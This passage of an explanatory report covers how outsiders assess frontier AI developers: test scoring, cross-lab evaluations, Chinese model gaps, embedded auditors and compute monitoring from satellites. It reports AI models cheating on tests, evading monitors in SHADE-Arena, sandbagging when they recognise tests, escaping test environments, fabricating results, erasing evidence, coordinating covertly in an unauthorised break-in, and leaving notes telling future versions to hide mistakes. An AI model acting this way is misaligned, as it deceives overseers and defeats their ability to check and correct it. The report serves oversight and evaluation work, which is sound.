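The best way to score cheating depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Counting it as failure suits a lower bound, because it credits the model only with tasks it solved as asked, even though the model might have been able to solve the others honestly too. Counting it as success measures the ability to get a passing mark by any means, which may matter more to someone worried about hacking. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating assumes that the model would otherwise have done as well on them as on the rest.

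The choice of scoring rule can reverse the ranking of rival developers. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, an estimate of 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Opus 4.6 and behind Anthropic's Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, Sol would be far ahead of Opus 4.6. A competitor wondering whether OpenAI had pulled ahead could therefore get either answer from the same test runs. It should require the same tasks, tools, budget and scoring rule for both developers, then check whether the ranking holds under a different rule. Even under METR's standard rule, Sol's interval of 5 to 40 hours is too wide to separate it from Opus 4.6.

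METR considered none of the three numbers robust. It still judged, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks and could not fully automate AI research. That judgment may well be right, but the test itself put no useful upper limit on Sol's capabilities. When METR evaluated an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it estimated a horizon between 75 and 350 minutes. Even the top of that range was under six hours, so the measurement gave much stronger support to METR's view that the model was low-risk.

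OpenAI also had the right to review METR's report on Sol before publication. The two had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR says it changed no conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information, and METR warned the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

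### When competitors test each other

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models, and each relaxed some of its external safety filters for the other. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) reports Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and compares them with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. OpenAI (2025) tested the same two Claude models.

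Most of the tests concerned behaviour, such as whether a model would help with a crime or flatter a deluded user. Anthropic found that o3 behaved at least as well as its own models, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to assist with misuse. OpenAI found that the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in tests of whether models make things up. The findings were useful to both companies but gave little indication of how far ahead either one was.

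The main exception was SHADE-Arena, which measures how well a model can carry out a harmful side task without a monitoring model noticing. The Claude models succeeded much more often than OpenAI's. Bowman and colleagues attributed most of the difference to their own software, which did not preserve the OpenAI models' hidden reasoning from one turn to the next. In other tests they used a text-only scaffold built for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool-use errors in about 6% of all transcripts. A competitor that took the SHADE-Arena scores at face value would have underestimated OpenAI because Anthropic's tools didn't suit OpenAI's models.

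OpenAI had a similar problem when it tested Claude. In one set of tests, it reused prompts that its staff had found had caused particular OpenAI models to fail. Claude did well, but OpenAI noted that the prompts might have missed Claude's own weaknesses. Both companies warned against exact comparisons.

Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models also left out the ones that mattered most to a competitor. Anthropic could not test o3-pro, then OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because Anthropic's tools did not support it. GPT-5 was not yet available during the tests, though OpenAI had launched it by the time the results came out in late August. The access also depended on goodwill. According to Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's special access soon after the tests in a dispute over terms of use.

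### Government tests of foreign models

CAISI, which is part of the US Commerce Department, can test a Chinese developer's model without the developer's consent if the model's weights have been released. In April 2026 CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested, on nine benchmarks in five fields. It found that DeepSeek was about eight months behind the US frontier, compared with about two months by DeepSeek's own figures.

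| Benchmark | Are the tasks public? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Yes | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Yes | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Yes | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | Yes | 32% (partly estimated) | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench (software) | No | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | Only to some third parties | 46% | 63% | 79% |

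DeepSeek kept up with the other models on the familiar public tests but fell behind on the two restricted ones. It may have been trained on material resembling the public tests. But it also did badly on the hacking tasks, which are public, and every model scored above 90% on the mathematics test, so the gap there could not have been large. DeepSeek's own report had left out the hacking, PortBench and ARC tests.

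To combine the results, CAISI adapted a method that examiners use for students. It assigns each model an ability score and each task a difficulty score, and a model's chance of solving a task depends on the difference between the two. DeepSeek scored 800 points, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. Every 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were more than 12 times DeepSeek's. The model with the score closest to DeepSeek's was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

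A sceptic in Beijing could object that CAISI is part of the US government and that DeepSeek's competitors are American. CAISI sensibly committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it was running the model properly. Anyone can download DeepSeek's weights and repeat the public tests. But CAISI keeps PortBench's tasks secret so that models can't train on them, which makes the results more convincing to CAISI but means that outsiders can't repeat the test and have to trust CAISI's report of it.

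CAISI's July report on GLM-5.2 found a similar mismatch. Z.ai placed the model between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but in CAISI's tests it did significantly worse on PortBench than the older Opus 4.6. CAISI found that the model matched GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, overall and Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, on cyber tasks.

UK AISI reached a comparable figure for cyber using a different method. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested models on 70 narrow hacking tasks, from beginner to expert level, with five attempts at each, and on a simulated network called The Last Ones, with ten runs. On the narrow tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed like the best closed models released four months before it. On the simulated network, it performed like Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. UK AISI therefore put the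 gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. It treated the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks and can't always tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or planning ability.

It also warned that it had probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it had made no special effort at elicitation for them, and that its results support no inference about abilities other than cyber.

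Because GLM-5.2's weights are open, CAISI could run it on its own servers. CAISI therefore knew exactly which model it was testing, and Z.ai could not change the model, limit its use or cut off access. Open weights also let testers repeat the work months later with better tools. They can retrain the model to remove its refusals, though CAISI did not do so. Testers can do none of this with a closed model unless the developer cooperates. CAISI tested US models with their outer safeguards disabled, a setting ordinary customers don't get.

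UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot released the weights. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, they could run only some of their tests, so they had to estimate its overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone, with a wider uncertainty interval than for other models.

These advantages don't extend to unreleased models: downloading GLM-5.2 reveals nothing directly about the model that Z.ai is training next.

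### How large is the gap?

Estimates of China's lag behind the United States differ because they measure different things.

| Source of estimate | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the US frontier, five fields | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and US models of equal ability | About 6 months overall, 4 in cyber |
| UK AISI, 2026 | Leading open-weight models and closed models, cyber only | 4 to 7 months |
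| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open-weight models and the frontier | 3 to 6 months |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 months |
| China Daily, October 2026 | Top Chinese and US models | Around 3% in performance |

The Mozilla and Epoch figures come from Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, which in November put the gap at up to nine months as Chinese developers lost access to rented chips. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) called its 3% figure the smallest gap on record. Both may be honest estimates. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek trailed GPT-5.5 by an average of two percentage points on three mathematics benchmarks and by 34 points on PortBench. A tester can make a percentage gap small by choosing easy tests. A gap in months is easier to interpret, but it depends on which older model the tester picks as the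 match.

Rankings are even less stable. Kimi K3 fell from third in the world on one index in July 2026 to ninth by September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). It fell because US companies had released better models.

All these estimates compare released models, so they understate the US lead if US developers wait longer than Chinese developers to release their models, and overstate it if Chinese developers wait longer.

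A gap measured in months also doesn't predict when the follower will catch up. UK AISI said that its estimate did not predict whether open models would repeat the large jumps in cyber ability that it saw in Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Part of the uncertainty concerns *distillation*, which means training a model on another model's outputs. In September, US agencies accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models this way, which several leading Chinese labs deny. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Moonshot's Kimi K3 trails so far on cyber tasks. If so, its higher scores on other tasks would be real, but they would be poor evidence of how fast Moonshot could advance if US companies blocked the copying.

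A precise measure of the US lead over China might not settle the political argument about whether to slow down. Qian notes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the past year have consistently placed Chinese models behind, but nobody Qian asked in Washington had a clear answer to how large a lead would be enough for the United States to slow down.

### Models that may recognise a test

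A model may recognise that it is being tested, which is known as *evaluation awareness*, and it may perform below its real ability. Testers therefore cannot safely assume, as they usually do, that a model is trying to do well and behaves as it would in ordinary use. METR observed that Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment.

When models can recognise tests, low scores become much weaker evidence, while high scores are less affected. If a model completes a hard task without cheating, it has the ability, whether or not it knew about the test. A failure could mean that the model lacks the ability, that the testers did not draw it out, or that the model held back. The better models become at recognising tests, the less a rival should rely on a low score, especially if it plans to slow down because of that score.

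Good behaviour in a test is similarly open to doubt. Sol's misconduct gave METR some reassurance, because the model cheated openly enough for people to notice, which suggested that they would notice worse tendencies too. METR said it might become *more* worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they could have learned to avoid detection. It added that a traditional test before release can't rule this out, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

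## What can auditors learn from inside a company?

A test of a finished model doesn't show what its developer is training next, or how the developer's models behave when its own staff use them. In 2026 several developers let independent assessors inside to look at both. The developers invited all of these assessors, most of which were small nonprofits. Each company controlled how much the assessors could see and publish, which limited what they could establish and what a rival could learn from their work.

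### Four levels of assurance

An audit can be right about everything it examined and still mislead people about the company. For example, an auditor might confirm that a company's flagship product is well controlled while the company's researchers use a different model with much wider permissions. Brundage and colleagues call this portfolio blindness, and their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) rank audits by how many such errors they can rule out.

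| Level | Length and cost | What the auditor sees | A claim it could support | What could still escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents | "In three weeks we found no evidence that this system reliably helps with new cyberattacks" | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
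| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Several systems in more depth, samples of training logs, compute records, decision records, staff from several departments | "The company followed its release procedure for this model" | Hidden training runs; problems in areas the auditor did not sample |
| AAL-3, high | Years; several million dollars a year | The inner workings of every model, full compute accounts, any decision or process the auditor asks about | "No undisclosed training run exceeded the agreed size" | Tampered monitoring equipment; collusion |
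| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, surprise inspections, hardware that auditors take apart | "The company kept to the limit, even allowing for attempts to evade it" | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

To check Tarn's promise not to start a training run above an agreed size, an auditor at AAL-1 has little more than Tarn's written statement. At AAL-2 it can compare the statement with Tarn's compute records and ask engineers about them, which would probably expose carelessness. But Tarn supplies the records and could leave out a data centre it rents under another name. The auditor cannot rule out a large hidden run until AAL-3, where it can account for all of Tarn's compute.

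Brundage and colleagues expect that a very sceptical party, one that assumes the company would exploit any chance to deceive, would not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high. They designed AAL-4 for such cases, such as cooperation between the United States and China. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 was achievable by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be achievable by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only if serious investment began soon. The inside investigations of 2026 are roughly at the first two levels, so they give much better evidence of what a company has than of what it lacks.

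### METR's Frontier Risk Report

Between February 16 and March 16, 2026, METR examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It wanted to know whether the AI agents working inside these companies could start a *rogue deployment*, a group of agents that runs by itself without any human knowing or approving. It published the results in May as the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

Each company let METR test its most capable internal model and read the model's raw *chain of thought*, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. Each also gave METR non-public information about the model's abilities, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how quickly its progress was changing. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which non-public facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report.

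METR sorted its evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one very robust. According to Futurism's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced*, METR did not think the agents could hide a large one from an active company investigation, or keep it running if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected this to change substantially within months.

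The evidence on motive included 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Some agents escaped from test environments and some fabricated results. Futurism describes one case in which an internal OpenAI model ignored an instruction to use particular software, then inserted code to erase the evidence of how it had reached its answer.

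METR did not need the companies' approval for the public report, and it considered this a real improvement on earlier arrangements. But the companies could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR also admits that it depends on good relations with the companies. It dropped some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main question.

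Any company could also withdraw silently before it approved the release of its own information. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company took part and then left. Untested firms posed the same problem for unraveling. METR stands by its conclusions and deserves credit for volunteering these details, but the companies that took part may have been those with the least to hide.

### The Hugging Face inquiry

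The Frontier Risk Report was about what agents might do. After the July break-in at Hugging Face, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, worked inside OpenAI to find out what a particular group of agents had done.

The investigators' main evidence was the agents' transcripts. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but Reuters reports that the work took six days over three visits. Because they noticed gaps in the data, they got a more complete set of transcripts, though only on the last visit. OpenAI may simply have struggled to assemble the records of an incident it had misunderstood for weeks. Even so, the investigators could not have asked about an omission that left no visible gap.

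In its August report on the inquiry, METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had reported in July that its agents broke in to steal the solutions to a cybersecurity benchmark. METR found instead that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored, and AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* gives a similar account. Locking up the answers would not necessarily stop an agent that is trying to find out how it will be graded. Hugging Face could study the damage to its own systems, but it would have needed OpenAI's transcripts to learn what the agents were trying to do.

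OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report. METR and Redwood also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed, and they praised the access they eventually got. But they acknowledged that when making decisions about drafting and redaction, they took into account the risk of discouraging other developers from inviting investigators in after a serious incident.

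Six days was also a short time to answer the questions METR had. In July it had argued that outside investigators should be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, The Decoder reports. This would help them find out what caused the misbehaviour and whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances. In its August report, METR called its investigation "brief".

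### From pledges to contracts

Both investigations were temporary. In his September 12 essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei proposed a more lasting arrangement, the *embedded evaluator*. This is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access comparable to an employee's. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that such a person could watch models being trained, follow decisions about them and talk directly to staff. Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access", and days later OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence".

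Anthropic announced on September 18 that it had chosen Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture, as its first evaluator. Faculty would test models and their safeguards, though the two companies were still working out many of the details. Late that month, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document lists independent evaluation as one of four safety measures but doesn't specify how to carry it out.

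Companies and evaluators therefore had to negotiate the terms in private. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. By then, more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, had signed a public letter asking for, at minimum, independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

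Anthropic had softened its position by October 15, when it announced its agreement with METR. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They still cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic worries about leaks of its architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, though it will generally try to share such details when the stakes justify it.

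OpenAI signed its four agreements in November. The table shows where each arrangement stood after that.

| Developer | Evaluator | What it examines | Terms and progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risk levels, incidents and company practices | Inside since October; Anthropic has no veto over findings but can require narrow redactions |
| Anthropic | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Review under way; needs approval to publish |
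| Anthropic | Faculty | Models, their alignment and their safeguards | Early stage, with more limited access and publication rights than METR |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports planned |
| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Scope of a second assessment, on monitoring, not yet settled |
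| OpenAI | Transluce, a nonprofit research lab | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; cannot publish results about internal-only models; longer follow-up intended for early 2027 |
| OpenAI | Goodfire, an AI research company | The internals of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers; will publish some findings |

These projects are useful, and Apollo's may prove the most useful. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, during its training, began leaving notes that advised future versions of itself to hide mistakes from users. Someone who tests only the finished model could easily miss that. But Mowshowitz notes that none of OpenAI's four projects checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. He considers that check an evaluator's primary job, and it is also the one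 a competitor would most want before relying on a promise to slow down.

The embedded programmes have produced little for outsiders to read so far. METR published three substantial reviews of Anthropic's work in October and November, but all came from earlier arrangements. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was a fairly light review of a single internal document. The other two came from an 11-week assessment that Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish described as separate from the embedded programme, according to ETV Bharat. Apollo gave no start date for its four months inside OpenAI, but it is unlikely to finish before March 2027.

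### Who pays, and who else they work for

Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

It concedes that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation. At AAL-3 and above, Brundage and colleagues would require the money to come from someone other than the audited company. METR already takes no payment for risk assessments, though companies give it free access and tokens. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

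Accenture also runs a joint business group with Anthropic, under a partnership the two announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial dealings with the companies they assess. Anthropic presents Accenture's commercial experience as an advantage, because a company that helps businesses use AI knows how they use it in practice. That experience is a good reason to hire Accenture to test products, but a weaker reason to trust it to report findings that could hurt a partner's sales.

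OpenAI's choice of Goodfire raises a similar question. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. OpenAI's answer is a set of protocols, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that cover disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods.

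### Who controls what evaluators publish

Both companies dispute that they want to control findings. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has already worked with decide their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new firms until they have established a working relationship. OpenAI said that it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports, that it redacts confidential information as standard practice, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

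Some evidence supports the companies. In May 2026 METR (2026) publicly concluded that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion, partly because Anthropic had relied on a weak staff survey. Anthropic had the right to veto the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues but redacted nothing. The companies' fear of leaks is also reasonable. METR (2026) disclosed that in May attackers tried and failed to reach its internal data through a part of its system it had exposed by mistake.

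Redaction has so far been a bigger problem than outright censorship. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the report on Anthropic's doubled pace, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose this and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR acknowledged that the public has to trust its judgement more than would be ideal. A rival can use the conclusion if it already trusts METR, but otherwise has little reason to change its mind.

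An unusual rule in Apollo's agreement with OpenAI bars Apollo from publishing what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI also can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Being able to report a refusal is better than silence, but if an employee warns Apollo about something that left no written trace, the public might learn only that OpenAI declined to confirm a statement.

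### Small teams and nervous employees

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators station in large banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that large banks get teams of examiners and decades of established process, while six people will spend most of their time keeping up with Anthropic's documents. METR's 11-week assessment had an even smaller team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

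Suppose Tarn's staff have filed 1,000 incident reports, five of which reveal something serious. Auditors who read a random tenth of them have about a 59% chance (0.9^5) of missing all five. They can improve their odds by searching for suspicious reports first, perhaps with AI tools. If Tarn chooses which reports they read, the chance of missing all five could be much higher.

To build capacity, Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, and Anthropic is in early talks with several more organisations. But more money won't quickly increase the number of people with the right expertise, and the planned rules against working for two developers at once would leave fewer of them available to each developer.

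Employees can partly make up for small audit teams by telling them where to look. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

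OpenAI's recent dismissals could make employees more cautious about talking to auditors. The company fired three safety researchers who, according to Mowshowitz, had been closely involved with METR's Hugging Face report. He describes the stated reason as inappropriate sharing of information during an outside collaboration on safety. All three have since criticised the November agreements, arguing that their structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants to. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled that during his last week he watched outside auditors bargain for small improvements in access, and asked colleagues why the auditors had to do this given Altman's public promise. OpenAI may have had good grounds to enforce its information policy. But an employee who saw three colleagues fired over this kind of contact might reasonably decide not to speak to an assessor at all.

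### What only an insider can establish

The clearest gain from inside access is knowledge of unreleased models. METR learned that Anthropic had finished training three such models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. This let METR include their scores when it estimated that Anthropic's rate of improvement on its own combined index of benchmarks was 1.9 times the rate before October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 in the system card for an earlier model, and Infobae reports that METR's figure was higher because it included the newer models.

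The difference between 1.7 and 1.9 is small compared with the uncertainty. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR's explanation of the speed-up may be more useful to a rival than the estimate itself. After reviewing data on training compute, METR was confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause, and it tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with research. A rival that watched only Anthropic's data centres could have missed this kind of speed-up.

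Auditors inside a company can also check its assessment of its own models. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR used a private version of the report and other internal data. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. An auditor with AAL-2 access could also establish whether a company followed its release procedure, or whether it had published only the favourable results of its internal tests. Outsiders can read the procedure and the published results, but can't compare them with what happened inside the company.

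An auditor with access to several companies could in principle tell which one is ahead, which is what a competitor would most obviously want to know. During its pilot in early 2026, METR had access to the strongest internal models of four rival companies at about the same time, but it deliberately avoided inviting comparisons between them. Newer arrangements may make such comparisons harder even for the evaluators. Clubic reports that METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work, and Reuters reports that companies have discussed barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Such restrictions protect trade secrets, but they could also prevent anyone from comparing what the auditors at different developers know, even if each auditor is well informed.

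## What can monitoring of computing power reveal?

Every audit inside a company in 2026 took place at the company's invitation. A rival state will seldom be invited, but it can photograph a developer's data centres from orbit, and the largest of them use as much electricity as a city. Private researchers already publish estimates based on commercial satellite images. These images reveal a lot about how much hardware a site holds, but much less about what the hardware is doing. A rival that wants to predict how good the next model will be has to make several further guesses.

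### From a satellite image to a training run

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how a research group estimates a site's computing power without the developer's cooperation. An analyst looks for a building with rows of cooling units, backup generators and a nearby electrical substation, which together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. The cooling units are the most useful clue, because nearly all the electricity chips use becomes heat. The analyst counts the units and their fans, estimates how much heat they can remove, and allows for heat from lights and power supplies. The result is the site's *IT power*, the electricity available to the computing equipment.

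Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers at a Google building in Omaha and estimated a capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure in a permit. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, it mistook condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. Epoch estimates that 80% of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, but it checked its cooling model partly against data it had also used to tune the model.

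Suppose Tarn has a site with 100 MW of IT power, and the analyst believes it is full of H100s, an Nvidia AI chip from 2022. Nvidia rates an eight-chip H100 server at up to 10.2 kW, or about 1.3 kW per chip. Epoch AI adds 14% for other computing equipment, for a total of a little over 1.4 kW per chip. The site can therefore hold about 71,000 chips.

An H100 can do at most about 2 × 10^15 operations a second with 8-bit numbers, and about 10^15 with the more precise 16-bit numbers. No training run reaches that speed for long, because chips wait for data and for one another. According to Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, developers commonly achieve around 50% of the maximum in training. With a more cautious 40%, 16-bit numbers and a run of 90 days (7.8 million seconds), the total is:

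71,000 chips × 0.4 × 10^15 FLOP per second × 7.8 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP

That is about twice the threshold in the California, New York and Illinois laws. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Changed assumption | Total FLOP |
|---|---|
| IT power is 1.4 times lower or higher | 1.6 or 3.1 × 10^26 |
| Chips run at 30% or 50% of maximum speed | 1.7 or 2.8 × 10^26 |
| Tarn trains with 8-bit numbers, still at 40% | 4.4 × 10^26 |
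| Half the chips serve customers | 1.1 × 10^26 |
| The run lasts 180 days | 4.4 × 10^26 |

These errors multiply. If the power estimate is 1.4 times too high, the chips run at 30% and half of them serve customers, the total is only 6 × 10^25. If the power estimate is 1.4 times too low and the chips run at 50% with 8-bit numbers, the total is nearly 8 × 10^26. The same photograph is consistent with both totals, which differ by a factor of 13. The extremes are unlikely, since some errors will cancel out, but a rival would be unwise to accuse Tarn of breaking a limit of 2 × 10^26 on this evidence.

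The analyst could also misidentify a site's chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Chinese site with 170 MW of IT power has the computing capacity of 81,000 H100s, or about 480 per megawatt. The figure in Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* is about 840 per megawatt, because Google's chips do more computing with the same electricity.

Electricity records help, but they also need interpretation. According to Epoch AI, whole sites need 20 to 50% more power than their computing equipment, and on average they draw only 60 to 80% of their capacity. A site with 100 MW of computing equipment might therefore average between 72 and 120 MW at the meter.

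Outsiders may not know whose training run is using the chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cautions that a machine's location does not necessarily show who uses it, since many can be used remotely. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as the user of the Omaha site but marks this "speculative", and says rental deals between developers and cloud companies are often secret.

A sceptical government could not easily check these estimates either. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI's public method doesn't explain in detail how to read the images, and that the research firm SemiAnalysis sells its own model privately.

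### From operations to capability

The last step, inferring what the model can do from total operations, is the least reliable. The compute needed for a given capability varies between developers because their algorithms differ, and it keeps falling as algorithms improve.

If better algorithms halve that requirement every year, after two years Tarn could match its 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP run with a quarter of the compute, or about 18,000 H100s at a 25 MW site. Better chips would reduce the site's power needs further. Epoch AI projects that by the third quarter of 2028 the Omaha site will have computing capacity equivalent to about 2,300 H100s per megawatt. At that density Tarn would need only about 8 MW, much less than analysts usually look for.

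Compute is better evidence of what a developer cannot do than of what it can. A training run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days would need about 32,000 H100s at the speed in the example. If a rival could show that Tarn had no more than 5,000, owned or rented, it could rule out such a run. It could not rule out a model as good as today's best, because performance also depends on the algorithms.

### Following chips from factory to customer

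Rivals can also estimate a country's computing power from how many chips its factories can make. AI chips need a special kind of memory that few companies make, so the supply of memory limits the supply of chips. Epoch AI projects that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China's entire domestic supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. Rivals can reach this conclusion without finding any Huawei data centres. But it covers only Huawei's production, and Chinese developers can also use foreign chips.

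Governments could track individual chips after they leave the factory. One method checks a chip's location by timing its reply to a trusted server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 km away. The chip needs a secret key that nobody can copy, or another machine could reply in its place. Senator Tom Cotton's Chip Security Act, a US bill from May 2025, proposed requiring location checks on advanced chips sold abroad. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built optional location software for its customers. Smugglers presumably wouldn't install it, so the voluntary version mostly helps honest owners show where their chips are.

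A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. A Chinese developer can rent a chip in Malaysia. The cloud company knows who pays and how many chips they rent, so identity checks on large customers would catch some developers that satellites miss. A developer could try to evade these checks by splitting its order among several providers or renting through a front company. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud companies to report violations by their users. If a company failed to report a violation it should have noticed, and the violation later came to light, investigators could suspect the company of complicity.

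Inspectors can check what is in a building far better than a satellite can. They could count chips and read serial numbers, and if they visited during construction, they could look for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do. But as the Oxford Martin researchers pointed out, inspectors can learn almost nothing about what the chips are computing by being in the room.

### DeepSeek's training cost

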